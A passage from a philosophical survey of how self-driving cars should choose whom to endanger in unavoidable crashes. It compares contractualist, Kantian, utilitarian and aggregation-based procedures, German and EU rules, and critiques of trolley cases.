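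They think it leaves out the difference between people who are involved in a crash and people who are not. Gogoll and Müller themselves left open, in a footnote, whether the people affected include pedestrians or only motorised traffic. Hübner and White would minimise harm among the involved but give the uninvolved special protection. They offer two definitions, without choosing between them:

- On the first, people are uninvolved if they would be unhurt without the car's intervention. This draws on Foot's distinction between duties not to injure and duties to aid.
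- On the second, people are uninvolved if they could legitimately expect to be safe, did not choose to enter traffic and gain nothing from self-driving cars. This follows an example of Thomson's in which a mayor has invited someone to picnic on a side track, promising that it is safe. The picnicker has a stronger claim on the mayor than five railway workers who knew the danger and earned extra pay for it.

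These definitions lead to different answers in the three-way case. Both the lone pedestrian and the passenger would be unhurt if the car went straight, so the first definition, taken literally, would require that. Hübner and White suggest a narrower rule against swerving into occupied areas, which would exclude going left but allow the car to hit the empty truck. Under the second definition, the answer depends on where people are standing. If the lone pedestrian is on the pavement and the other four are in the road, the car may not go left, and it minimises harm by going right. If all five are in the road, it may go left.

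The comparison with the survival lottery is not exact, because the doctors use the healthy person as a means and the car does not use the lone pedestrian in this way. Self-interested people might also agree to protect pavements. Hübner and White note that some people want to be sure that nobody will target them in certain places, and a bargainer could accept slightly more risk elsewhere in return. But such a bargainer would give up the protection if it required too much extra risk, whereas Hübner and White think that we owe it to people on the pavement whether or not it benefits everyone else.

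### Comparing one complaint at a time

Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection counts only some objections to a principle. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) lists three conditions that an objection must meet. It must be personal, so nobody may object merely that the world would contain more deaths. It must be individual, so four pedestrians may not combine their losses into one objection. It must also be generic, so that anyone in the same position could raise it. For example, a pedestrian may object to losing her life, but not on the ground that she is this particular person.

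If a complaint is measured by the loss in a person's chance of survival, the RISK version has the same result as under maximin. The passenger's complaint against going right is 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the lone pedestrian and 0.59 for each of the four, so the car goes straight.

But for Scanlon, the strength of a complaint depends on more than survival chances. The passenger chose to ride in the car and benefits from it, which may weaken the passenger's complaint. If a designer reduced that complaint by more than about a quarter, it would fall below 0.59 and the car would go right. If the lone pedestrian had instead ignored a red signal, reducing the pedestrian's complaint by more than about a seventh would send the car left. Scanlon's theory explains why such facts matter but does not determine how large the reductions should be.

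In the CERTAIN version, the victims' complaints are equally strong because each victim loses a whole life. Scanlon argued that the number of people on each side may break such a tie. If killing four people were treated as no worse than killing one, each of the other three could complain that their presence had made no difference. This argument rules out going straight. The choice between left and right again depends on whether the passenger's decision to ride weakens their complaint.

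The strength of a complaint also depends on when it is made. A crash policy covers many emergencies, and people could object to it either as someone who might be hit or as the person who is eventually hit. Before any crash, people who are equally likely to end up in each position have no complaint against the harm-minimising rule, because it gives each of them the best odds. Once the car is heading for someone, that person has a very strong complaint.

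Marcos-Vidal and colleagues have turned the comparison into a formal system. Each argument for or against an action belongs to one person and concerns one value, such as well-being or privacy. Its weight reflects how strongly the action affects that value for that person. The system follows the weightiest argument, however many oppose it. For example, a pedestrian's argument for turning the car outweighs the owner's argument that turning would scratch it. A system that allowed only conclusions acceptable to everyone might fail to decide even this case.

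If the weights matched the losses above, this system would send the car straight in the RISK version. In the CERTAIN version, the lone pedestrian's argument against going left would have the same weight as an argument for it from any of the four. Equal arguments defeat each other, and the system has no equivalent of Scanlon's tie-breaker, so it would reach no verdict.

People could also abuse the weights by exaggerating how much they care, as Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, designers would usually assign the weights or infer them from the situation. The designers would therefore have made the moral judgements, even though the system would calculate the comparison correctly.

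### Ethical Valence Theory

A related approach lets the car weigh people's claims directly. In Ethical Valence Theory, which Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) set out in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, every road user has a claim to safety, and the claim is stronger if the person would be hurt more badly. Each person also has a "valence", which represents how acceptable the public finds it to satisfy that person's claim. The procedure has four steps:

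1. The car checks whether every manoeuvre would endanger its passengers, endanger someone else or break a traffic rule. If so, the ethical procedure replaces the ordinary planner.
2. For each person and manoeuvre, it estimates harm by multiplying the change in speed at impact by a factor for physical vulnerability. It averages this harm over the different collisions that the manoeuvre might cause.
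3. It ranks the road users by valence. In one illustrative ranking, young pedestrians come first, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers.
4. It applies a "moral profile", a rule for balancing the passengers' claims against everyone else's.

Evans and colleagues give two example profiles. "Risk-averse altruism" protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts the car's passenger at severe risk. "Threshold egoism" protects the passenger unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk. A risk is severe if the change in speed exceeds about 25 km/h for a pedestrian or 28 km/h for someone in a head-on collision.

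Suppose everyone in the three-way case is an adult under 65, and hitting anyone, or the truck, counts as a severe risk to whoever bears the impact. The four pedestrians rank highest because the theory gives preference to the group with more highly ranked members. An altruistic car goes left because that protects them without severely endangering its passenger. An egoistic car goes right and hits the truck because going straight or left would severely endanger people who rank above its passenger. Only the "egoistic" car sacrifices its passenger, a reversal that also occurs in a simulation by Evans and colleagues.

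The ranking can outweigh almost everything else. If the lone pedestrian is a child and the others are adults, the altruistic car drives at the four adults. If the passenger is a child and all the pedestrians are adults, the egoistic car also goes straight, because this raises the child's chance of survival from 0.95 to 0.99.

Evans and colleagues present these settings as illustrations, not recommendations. They recognise that the German ethics commission forbids distinctions by age, and that a permissible ranking might distinguish only between types of road user, such as cyclists and pedestrians. They include valences because they think people will not accept cars that ignore public expectations, including a passenger's expectation that the car will show some partiality.

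The theory borrows Scanlon's ban on adding up claims, although it does count numbers when it ranks groups. A more important difference, which Evans and colleagues acknowledge, is that Scanlon asks people to assess principles, while the car assesses claims under a principle its designers have already chosen. An adult pedestrian could reasonably object to a ranking that puts a child passenger's extra four percentage points ahead of the pedestrian's life, but the car has no step for considering that objection.

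### Reasons that citizens can share

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose book Hölzer reviews, hold that the public must decide whom cars save. But a majority can vote for an unfair rule, and even a fair rule may rest on a moral theory that many citizens reject.

Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, apply Rawls's later political philosophy to this problem. Because self-driving cars put people's lives and bodily integrity at risk, they argue, a liberal democracy must regulate the cars to protect people's rights to both, and the regulation must be legitimate. But reasonable citizens hold, and will continue to hold, incompatible religions, philosophies and moral theories. A rule that only a utilitarian or only a Kantian has reason to accept would therefore not be legitimate.

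Brändle and Schmidt take a position between Himmelreich's and Keeling's. Himmelreich holds that self-driving cars pose a mainly political problem, which calls for a compromise between people with different values. Keeling replies that a society might agree on an immoral rule, and that we would then have a moral reason to reject it. Brändle and Schmidt agree with Himmelreich that no single moral theory should settle the matter, and with Keeling that public acceptance is not enough.

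Their solution starts from the moral commitments that all reasonable citizens in a society already share, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Citizens then work out which rule best fits these commitments, revising their principles and their judgements about cases until they form a coherent whole. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. The same process produces both the moral justification and the public's acceptance of it, so experts don't first find the right answer and then try to persuade the public to accept it.

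This rules out a crash policy defended only by a sacred text, the principle of utility, Kant's universal-law test or its own popularity. Brändle and Schmidt include Leben's algorithm among proposals that often rest on a particular moral doctrine, so Rawls's later work gives a reason not to impose the rule that Leben drew from his earlier work.

But the approach does not rule out the policies themselves if citizens can defend them in shared terms. Suppose citizens agree that every life has equal value, that status should not affect who is saved, and that fewer deaths are better when nobody has a special claim to protection. They could then exclude going straight in the CERTAIN version without accepting utilitarianism. To choose between left and right, they would also have to agree on whether people who ride in cars should bear more of the risk. Brändle and Schmidt expect some societies to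 share more commitments than others, so the justified rule may differ between countries.

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* proposes a more practical way to filter public opinion. It discards preferences that no reasonable ethical theory supports, such as preferences for sparing people because of their sex or religion, however popular they are. Since both utilitarians and contractualists may have reasons to consider age, the method would allow a debate about it that the German commission's guidelines exclude.

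In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez go further and treat the choice of algorithm as political instead of moral. An individual driver asks "What shall I do?", while a community regulating cars asks what "we" should do about our ends. On their view, a policy is good if it promotes the community's chosen ends, so there is no need to find shared moral premises. But if those ends included protecting the community's richest members, a policy of sparing them in crashes would count as good, the kind of result that worried Keeling.

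### Why these terms?

All these contracts face the objection that their terms already contain much of the moral content they are meant to justify. Gogoll and Müller derive harm minimisation from self-interest only by giving everyone an equal chance of being in each position, which comes close to assuming that everyone counts equally. Scanlon protects the lone pedestrian against the four by forbidding the four to combine their complaints. A utilitarian will ask why they may not, and calling a combined complaint unreasonable does not answer the question. Brändle and Schmidt seek agreement only among reasonable citizens, so the result depends heavily on who counts as reasonable.

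Suikkanen, in *Contractualism*, notes a related charge that Scanlon's theory is redundant. If the lone pedestrian can reasonably reject a rule because it would kill an innocent bystander, the killing itself seems to explain why the rule is wrong, and the test of rejection adds nothing. Nyholm makes a more practical objection to Leben, Gogoll and Müller. After a crash, people will want to know which moral value justified what the car did, and they can't learn that from a story about self-interested bargainers.

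A contractualist can answer the charge of redundancy fairly well. The loss of a life explains why someone objects to a rule, but every rule for the three-way case gives somebody that objection. Whether a rule is wrong also depends on what other people would lose under the alternatives, and the test makes that comparison. This also answers Nyholm, because being able to justify a rule to each person it affects is itself a moral value.

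As for the terms, a contractualist can point out that every procedure needs some moral premise. The harm-minimising rule, for instance, assumes that we can add up harms to different people. We can also argue about the terms directly. For example, we might hide people's identities because nobody should get a better rule merely for owning a car, and people may agree on this more easily than on whether the car should hit the truck. Under reflective equilibrium, we can also revise the terms if they lead to unacceptable results, such as a car that drives at forty people to improve one person's chances slightly.

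This reply shows that the terms need not be arbitrary, but it limits what a contract can settle. If we keep adjusting the terms until they produce the answers we already accept, the contract gives those answers little independent support. A carmaker also can't use a contract to resolve a dispute between a utilitarian and a follower of Scanlon, because the two would first have to agree on whether the four pedestrians may combine their objections.

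## Adding up lives and steering into someone: where the procedures disagree

Each manoeuvre in the three-way case is recommended by at least one procedure. The table covers cases in which everyone involved is an adult and nobody has broken a traffic law.

| Procedure | CERTAIN version | RISK version |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-minimising rule | Left or right | Left |
| Universal-law test alone | Any | Any |
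| Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's three principles | No instruction | Left |
| Lindner and Bentzen's narrower test with their meritorious principle | Left or right | Cannot represent it |
| Wright's fallback where the law is silent | Left or right | Not specified |
| Schmidt's strict duty not to kill | Straight | Straight, if the duty covers risking a death |
| Scharding's weighted lottery | Straight 1/6, left 5/12, right 5/12 | Not specified |
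| Leben's 2017 algorithm | Any, at random | Straight |
| Leximin | Left or right | Straight |
| Gogoll and Müller's mandatory setting | Left or right | Left |
| Hübner and White, if only the lone pedestrian is on the pavement | Right | Right |
| Scanlon's test, if only survival counts | Left or right | Straight |
| Ethical Valence Theory, altruistic profile | Left | Left |
| Ethical Valence Theory, egoistic profile | Right | Right |
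| Lawlor's lane-keeping rule | Straight | Straight |

The moral theory behind a procedure does not reliably predict its answer. The Kantian procedures give answers ranging from "any manoeuvre" to "no instruction", and two procedures can send the car the same way for unrelated reasons. In the RISK version, Leben and Scanlon send it straight because each of the four pedestrians has less to lose than the lone pedestrian, while Schmidt and Lawlor do so because they object to steering into someone who was safe.

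### Adding up losses

Rawls objected that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. Someone may sensibly accept a painful operation to be healthier later, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, as if one person's gain could make up for another's loss. When the car goes left, the four pedestrians live, but their survival doesn't compensate the lone pedestrian who dies.

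This is true, but whichever way the car goes, the person it kills gets nothing in return. A critic of aggregation needs a further argument to show that numbers should not matter, and John Taurek gave one in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his example, one man needs the whole supply of a drug to survive, and five other people need a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance, since each stands to lose one life and nobody stands to lose more. He also thought that if the one man owned the drug, he could keep it without doing wrong. Taurek concluded that the five deaths are not simply "worse" in a way that would oblige everyone else to prevent them.

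Taurek allowed one exception: a rescue service that belongs to a whole community may have a duty to save the larger group, if the members could all have agreed to that policy beforehand. A carmaker also chooses a policy in advance, so even Taurek's followers might let it count lives. Their reason would be that everyone could have agreed to the policy, not that four deaths are worse than one.

Scanlon replied to Taurek that a coin toss treats the additional people as if they were not there. Frances Kamm developed a related argument, which applies to the CERTAIN version as follows:

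1. The lone pedestrian's death would be as bad as the death of the first of the four, since neither person matters more.
2. The deaths of all four would be worse than the death of the first alone, because three more people would lose their lives and nobody would gain.
3. The deaths of all four would therefore be worse than the lone pedestrian's death.

The argument never adds one person's loss to another's. Taurek would reject its first step, because he denied that a death is bad except for particular people. His view has a serious drawback for a carmaker, which could not object to a design that killed more people than necessary, as long as different people died.

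Kamm's argument works only if the individual losses are equal. In the RISK version, going left lowers the lone pedestrian's probability of survival by 0.69, while going straight lowers that of each of the four by 0.59, so the first step fails. Many philosophers therefore favour limited aggregation, which lets numbers count between harms that are roughly comparable. In Scanlon's example, a technician is trapped under equipment at a television station, and rescuers can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting a football match. Scanlon thinks they should do so however many millions are watching.

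Alex Voorhoeve defends a rule of this kind in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). In a simplified version, a person's loss counts only if it is at least a fraction *r* of the largest loss on the other side, and the car adds up the losses that count. This is the harm-minimising rule when *r* is 0, and only equal losses count together when *r* is 1. A loss of 0.59 is about 0.86 of a loss of 0.69, so the car goes left unless *r* is higher than that. A follower of Scanlon could use this rule to keep the car from driving at forty pedestrians, and still deny that any number of bruises could outweigh a life.

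But the rule can go round in circles. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and the car has these options:

| Manoeuvre | People harmed | Loss to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 3 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| C | 7 | 0.35 | 2.45 |

A is better than B, and B is better than C, because in both comparisons every loss counts and the first option has the lower total. But a loss of 0.35 is too small to count against a loss of 1, which makes C better than A, so whichever manoeuvre the car chooses, another would have been better.

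The designer could break the circle by comparing every loss with the largest one in the whole table. The losses under C would then not count, and the car would choose C. But if the planner had never generated A, the car would have chosen B. Its choice between B and C would depend on a trajectory it would reject anyway, which is awkward for software that generates many candidates.

Adding up every harm avoids these puzzles but means accepting that enough small harms outweigh a life. If a bruise counts as a ten-thousandth of a death, the harm-minimising rule would let one person die to spare 10,001 people a bruise. No single crash offers that choice, but a fleet's braking policy might, because harder braking bruises many passengers and occasionally saves a pedestrian. Societies accept some trade-offs like this, for example when they set speed limits above walking pace. This makes full aggregation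 easier to defend for policies than for individual emergencies. Refusing to aggregate at all is harder to defend, because a car would then drive at forty people to give one person a slightly better chance.

### Killing someone by staying in the lane

Foot's distinction between negative and positive duties implies that a driver who must hit either five people or one should hit the one, but that someone who could aid five people only by killing one should not kill that person. Applying the distinction to a self-driving car therefore depends on whether the car kills the people ahead by staying in its lane or merely fails to save them.

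Thomson later changed her mind about the bystander at the switch. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), she gave the bystander a third option, turning the trolley onto himself. Few people think he has to do that for five strangers. Thomson argued that if he is unwilling to sacrifice himself, he may not sacrifice the one workman instead. She concluded that he must leave the switch alone even when he cannot sacrifice himself, because the workman has not volunteered either.

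Hölzer treats Thomson's change of mind as a precedent for no longer regarding a swerve as an option. But her new conclusion was about the bystander, and she still agreed with Foot that the driver may turn, because he will kill five people if he does not. The precedent helps Hölzer only if a self-driving car resembles the bystander rather than the driver.

The three-way case has the same three options, with the passenger in the bystander's place. If the passenger had chosen the car's crash setting, Thomson's argument would count against sacrificing the lone pedestrian to save the four. It would not support a manufacturer's decision to send the car into the truck, because the manufacturer would be giving up someone else's life. The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) raised a similar worry about a car that meets children on a hillside road. A human driver could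 decide to go over the cliff to save them. If a programmer makes that decision, it may be the right one, but the driver has not made it.

Keeling describes a case in which the car really is a bystander. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the pedestrians and kill them. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the skid, leaving the pedestrians unhurt. The harm-minimising rule requires the car to ram him. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, because a duty to kill the motorcyclist would be too demanding, and infers that avoiding harm cannot be all that matters.

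A rule utilitarian might agree that the car should brake, because people would be terrified of cars that accelerate into them. Still, the case isolates the distinction between killing and letting die quite well. Ramming the motorcyclist would not use him as a means on Thomson's test, since the pedestrians would be safe if he vanished. The relevant fact seems to be that the car did not create the danger and would have to kill to remove it.

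That also limits what the case can show about lane-keeping. In the three-way case, the car is the danger, because its motor brought it up to speed and its software is still steering. A car that drives into four people seems to kill them whether or not it has turned, unless one assumes, as Schmidt does, that turning is forbidden.

*The New Trolley Problem* argues that the distinction between doing and allowing harm depends on how we understand a driverless car's behaviour, which kinds of car people develop, and what we expect of those who put them on the road. An assistance system that takes over only in emergencies is much like Thomson's bystander, because a human has driven towards the four pedestrians and the system would have to redirect the car into somebody else to save them. Software that has driven the whole journey is more like Foot's driver. The same swerve might therefore be harder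 to justify for the assistance system than for a robotaxi.

Someone who thinks the distinction matters, but not absolutely, can include it in the calculation. Keeling points out that a car's utility function can value a death differently depending on whether the car killed the person or let them die. Suppose that staying in the lane only lets the four die, and that killing someone counts *k* times as much as letting someone die. The car then stays in its lane only if *k* is above 4 in the CERTAIN version, or above about 3.3 in the RISK version. With forty people ahead in the CERTAIN version, *k* would have to exceed 40. Schmidt's rule gives the same answer for any number of people, so no finite *k* can reproduce it.

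The rule never to swerve into anyone, which people often equate with Kantian ethics, needs two premises. The first is that killing one person is always worse than letting several die, and the second is that a car that stays in its lane does not kill the people it hits. Schmidt accepts both, but Kleingeld doubts the first and Wright rejects the second. The mere-means principle implies neither premise, and it permits a swerve as long as hitting someone is not what saves the others. There are also non-Kantian reasons to stay in the lane. Hölzer and Davnall recommend braking there because the results of a swerve are uncertain.

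The view that the car kills either way also has a drawback. It implies that the lone pedestrian, who was safe until the car turned, has no stronger claim than the people already in its path. Some who hold this view could still give his claim a little extra weight, enough to settle a near-tie but not enough to outweigh three more deaths.

### Fault and the choice to ride

Trolley cases usually leave out who caused the danger and any special duty a manufacturer owes its passengers. Keeling grants that both may matter in real crashes, but argues that this does not make the other factors irrelevant. In the three-way case, either could change the answer. For example, the four pedestrians might have stepped out illegally, and the passenger chose to travel in a machine that can kill people.

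The argument for counting fault is that somebody has to bear the harm, and it seems fairer to place it on those who could have avoided creating the danger. A lone pedestrian who obeyed the signal can reasonably ask why he should die to save people who crossed on a red light. Placing the harm on them need not be a punishment, and nobody thinks they deserve to die for crossing.

A car can detect where people are, but seldom why they are there. A pedestrian in the road may be a child chasing a ball, or someone avoiding a blocked pavement. Even when someone is clearly at fault, the fault may be slight, and a rule that ignored the lives of careless people would be far out of proportion to what they did.

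The passenger's choice differs because riding in a car is legal. The argument for giving passengers more of the risk is that they benefit from the journey while exposing others to a heavy, fast machine, whereas pedestrians endanger almost nobody. This is more convincing for an adult who bought a car for convenience than for a child in the back seat or someone with a disability who has no other way to get to hospital. Pedestrians also benefit from motor traffic when they order a delivery or call an ambulance.

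How much these facts affect the car's choice depends on how close the options are. A harm-minimising car in the RISK version would go right instead of left if it discounted the passenger's risk by just over 8 per cent. It would drive at four jaywalkers only if it discounted their risk by about 69 per cent. A designer can therefore let responsibility decide between close options without heavily discounting the risk to anyone.

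Only some of the procedures allow such a discount. Scanlon's test handles fault most naturally, because a person's choices can weaken their complaint. Wright can leave the matter to the law, which divides blame between negligent parties. Utilitarians have no reason to discount a careless person's death in itself, but may do so if the discount makes people more careful. Leben's algorithm uses only survival chances, and Lindner and Bentzen's test uses only causes, goals and effects. Kim and colleagues' autonomy principle protects jaywalkers as fully as anyone else, though a passenger's informed consent to the risk would change the result.

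### What the German rules decide

*How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) recounts a case from 1915 that is very like the three-way case. The German lawyer Josef Kohler imagined a car that can no longer stop, with people ahead of it and on both sides. He asked whether the law may punish the driver for steering into one of them, and answered "certainly not". In 1951, Hans Welzel likewise excused a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car from a crowded passenger train and kills three workers.

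Kirchmair warns against programming cars based on these answers. Kohler and Welzel asked whether to punish someone who had already acted in an emergency, whereas a legislature has to decide beforehand what all cars should do. The Ethics Commission made the same distinction. It said that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable, and that programmers cannot simply convert this judgment into code.

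The commission had fourteen members, among them lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from two carmakers. Its ninth rule forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The rule then makes three further statements:

- Cars may not "offset" one victim against another.
- "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."
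- People who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who do not.

The first two are hard to reconcile, and the commission's explanation shows that its members disagreed. It begins with a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court overturned a power to shoot down hijacked aircraft. The court held that killing the innocent people on board to save others would treat them as mere instruments. The commission thought programming a car was different, because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. A program that minimised the number of victims could be compatible with human dignity if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people even though it was in their interest beforehand.

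The commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It calls any killing by an automated vehicle a wrong and says that nobody has a duty to die for others out of solidarity. It adds that the answer may be different if several lives are already in imminent danger, in which case it seems reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people. The commission reached no consensus on this point and asked for further study.

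In the three-way case, where the car may go depends on whether the lone pedestrian counts as already in danger. If he does, the car may go left. If he does not, it must go straight, because going left would offset his life against those of the four and going right would impose a duty of solidarity on the passenger. Kirchmair reads the exception broadly enough to cover Kohler's driver, but the text does not make clear whether it does.

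Equal risk reduction is also a very demanding condition. In the RISK version, going left instead of straight makes people who only walk much safer but people who only ride slightly less safe. The commission's justification would work for people who both walk and ride, but only if "in equal measure" means that everyone gains something overall.

The legislature adopted some of these rules and left out the difficult ones. The 2021 act requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

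1. It avoids and reduces harm.
2. If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
3. If harm to one human life or another is unavoidable, it does not weight them by personal characteristics.

The act omits both the ban on offsetting victims and the protection for uninvolved people. Its instruction to reduce harm seems to count against driving at the four, but the act does not explicitly permit a car to kill one person to save them. Paulo (2023), in *The Trolley Problem in the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, criticises the act for neither permitting nor prohibiting such trade-offs.

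A 2022 decree added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", after a company representative said that its cars would put their occupants first. The rule forbids a car to put the protection of its occupants above that of other road users and uninvolved people. A European Union regulation from the same year contains a similar rule and adds that cars should take account of road users' vulnerability. In the CERTAIN version, the Mercedes rule would forbid a policy of always going left to spare the passenger. A coin toss between left and right would comply, and so would a policy of always going right, because the rule does not stop a car from putting people outside it first.

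Kirchmair mainly objects that silence about numbers leaves the decision to manufacturers. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life, and every policy puts some lives at risk. A state that forbids cars from saving the larger group lets more people die, while one that requires it shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller group. Choosing at random would lead to more deaths over time. Kirchmair thinks the convention neither prohibits nor requires minimising deaths, but that the duty to protect life may well favour it.

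Some of the supporting arguments are weaker. Kirchmair observes that the law punishes genocide differently from murder, and so distinguishes between one death and many. But a law can treat many killings as worse than one without allowing anyone to kill one person to save several. The better argument is that all road users face similar dangers and could accept a rule before knowing which group they will be in. It has the same weakness as the commission's argument, because people who mostly walk face different dangers from people who mostly ride.

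The law has changed little since then. In May 2026, *Autonomes Fahren*, a briefing from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), still listed the same requirements for accident avoidance. Further amendments to the Road Traffic Act took effect on 1 July 2026 (AUTO BILD, *Punktehandel wird ab 1. Juli hart bestraft!*), but the only changes to automated driving rules that a Bundestag committee's summary mentions are in terminology. The rules also govern very few cars so far. According to the research service, cars that can drive without constant human supervision are not yet common in Germany, and early in 2026 Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced they would drop such systems from their ranges because of high costs and low demand.

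### The dispute over Paulo and Kirchmair's book

In their 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Paulo and Kirchmair tried to fill the gap by recommending that cars reduce risk, put humans before other interests, ignore personal characteristics, save the greater number, obey traffic rules, and avoid active interference and deliberate killing as far as possible.

Paulo and Kirchmair permit a swerve that saves a larger group, but not every sacrifice that would do so. In their "Microcar" case, the brakes of an empty self-driving car have failed and it is heading for five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to steer a small self-driving car, with one person inside, into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair think this would be wrong for the same reason as pushing a man off a footbridge. Paulo had already argued in 2023 that nobody should program cars according to a moral theory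 that cannot account for both the bystander and footbridge cases. This would exclude the plain harm-minimising rule, which would sacrifice the person in the microcar, and Schmidt's view, which would forbid the bystander to turn the trolley.

Hölzer's review, published in December 2025, objects that Paulo and Kirchmair rely on this pair of judgements while admitting that no explanation of them has convinced many philosophers. Hölzer also thinks they reversed a survey result they cite as evidence that most people would save the greater number. The book proposes human rights as a tie-breaker in unclear cases. Hölzer replies that human rights can rule out some policies, such as sparing the young, without identifying a single correct one. In the three-way case, for instance, the lone pedestrian and the passenger have the same right to life.

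Hölzer finds support for braking by default in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. The regulation allows a car to evade a collision only if three conditions hold: evading is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users, it does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path, and it does not force another vehicle to brake harder than is manageable. Hölzer argues that this regulation and the German act agree, since both are meant to minimise harm and a car can reduce harm by swerving only if it can foresee the result.

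The regulation and the act agree when the result of a swerve is unclear, but they disagree in the CERTAIN version. In that version, swerving left or right would save three lives on balance, and the car has this information. The regulation would forbid both swerves because one would hit a pedestrian and the other a truck. The car would therefore brake in its lane and kill four people, whereas the act's first requirement seems to favour saving them.

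Hölzer's second argument does not depend on uncertainty. Such dilemmas would mostly arise because someone had broken the law, and it seems wrong that law-abiding people should die as a result. This is a good reason to stay in the lane if the people ahead ran into the road. But if they are crossing on a green light and the car's brakes have failed, they are the law-abiding ones, and the argument no longer supports staying in the lane.

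## From certain deaths to probabilities of injury

A self-driving car travelling between a truck and a cyclist has to choose its position in the lane. Moving towards the cyclist increases the risk to the cyclist, while moving towards the truck increases the risk to the car's passengers because the truck is so heavy. Geisslinger (2024) uses this example in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* to show that a car distributes risk even on journeys where nobody gets hurt.

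Some critics think ethicists should study choices like this one instead of trolley cases. As Keeling defines it, a trolley case offers two actions with known consequences and people whose interests the car cannot all satisfy. The CERTAIN version differs from a trolley case only in having a third option. Critics object that real cars will never face trolley cases, that we learn little about risk from cases with known outcomes, that modern cars do not follow written rules, and that the question is political. Keeling has replied to all four objections.

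### Could a car face such a choice?

Himmelreich (2018) argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* that a trolley case requires both an unavoidable collision and a car with enough control to choose whom it hits, and that these conditions may not occur together. If a general system failure caused the emergency, the car probably cannot steer. If a pedestrian steps in front of a slow-moving, working car, the car can choose, but swerving into a wall might only injure its passenger, while the pedestrian might die. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, the car may not have time to swerve.

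Himmelreich questions whether these cases are technically possible, and accepts that engineering facts must settle the question. He does not argue that such cases are too rare to matter, since even rare cases will occur over enough driving.

The worry is weaker when the choice is between pedestrians, because the car doesn't have to be going fast enough to kill its passenger. Suppose a car travelling at 80 km/h can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate sideways at 5 m/s². It needs about 31 metres to stop but only about 20 metres to move two metres to the side. If someone steps out 25 metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time but can steer around them, perhaps into somebody else. Braking would still cut its speed to about 35 km/h by the time it hit the person ahead, who would be much more likely to survive than someone it hit at 80 km/h. So the car does have a choice, but its options carry unequal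 risks.

Keeling grants, for the sake of argument, that cars will never meet a trolley case. He compares these cases to the ideal gas law, which describes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law describes many real gases well. Similarly, an artificial case can show that some feature of an action matters by holding everything else fixed. For example, people react differently to Foot's tram driver and Thomson's surgeon, which suggests that something besides the amount of harm matters.

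The comparison with physics is limited because physicists have tested the ideal gas law by measuring real gases, whereas nobody can check a moral principle against an independent measurement of right and wrong. The evidence for the principle is how people react to the cases, so Keeling's reply depends on those reactions being reliable.

### Should designers trust reactions to cases?

In *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, Königs (2022) treats the trolley problem as a paradox. People judge the bystander and footbridge cases differently, although at first there seems to be no morally relevant difference between them. The two judgements and that first impression cannot all be right.

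For Königs, an optimistic solution requires finding the principle behind the two reactions and showing that it is plausible in its own right. The second step is needed because the reactions might depend on something irrelevant. If people's answers varied with the victims' hair colour, we would distrust the answers rather than conclude that hair colour matters. On the pessimistic solution, the reactions do not reflect any morally relevant difference. Königs finds this more plausible, and advises designers to discount their reactions to particular crashes and rely on more general judgements.

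Unlike trolley cases, real crashes involve risk, legal responsibility and many decision-makers, but he does not dismiss trolley research on those grounds. Designers cannot copy an answer from a trolley case because of these differences, but they could still apply a principle that such cases had revealed, if anyone found one.

If Königs is right, Paulo's demand that a crash rule fit both the bystander and footbridge cases is much weaker, and so is Keeling's argument from the skidding motorcyclist. Utilitarians benefit most, because they start from a general claim about equal well-being that often conflicts with reactions to particular cases. But Kantians have general judgements too, such as that we should not use people merely as tools, which someone can believe without knowing the footbridge case.

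### Cars that learn

Trolley cases suit software that follows explicit principles. Himmelreich points out that engineers often train neural networks on examples instead, so the system may contain no rule that anyone wrote. This is one reason Keeling would use trolley cases to inform engineers rather than to program cars. His example is a principle of Frances Kamm's, which may permit killing someone if the event that kills them itself saves a larger number of people, but not if the death is merely a means to saving those people.

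Training a car on human driving still involves moral choices. Himmelreich cites studies in which drivers' willingness to give way varied with age, race and income, and a car that learned from those drivers would copy their discrimination. Schäffner sees an apparent paradox in replacing human drivers because they cause too many accidents and then training cars to drive like them.

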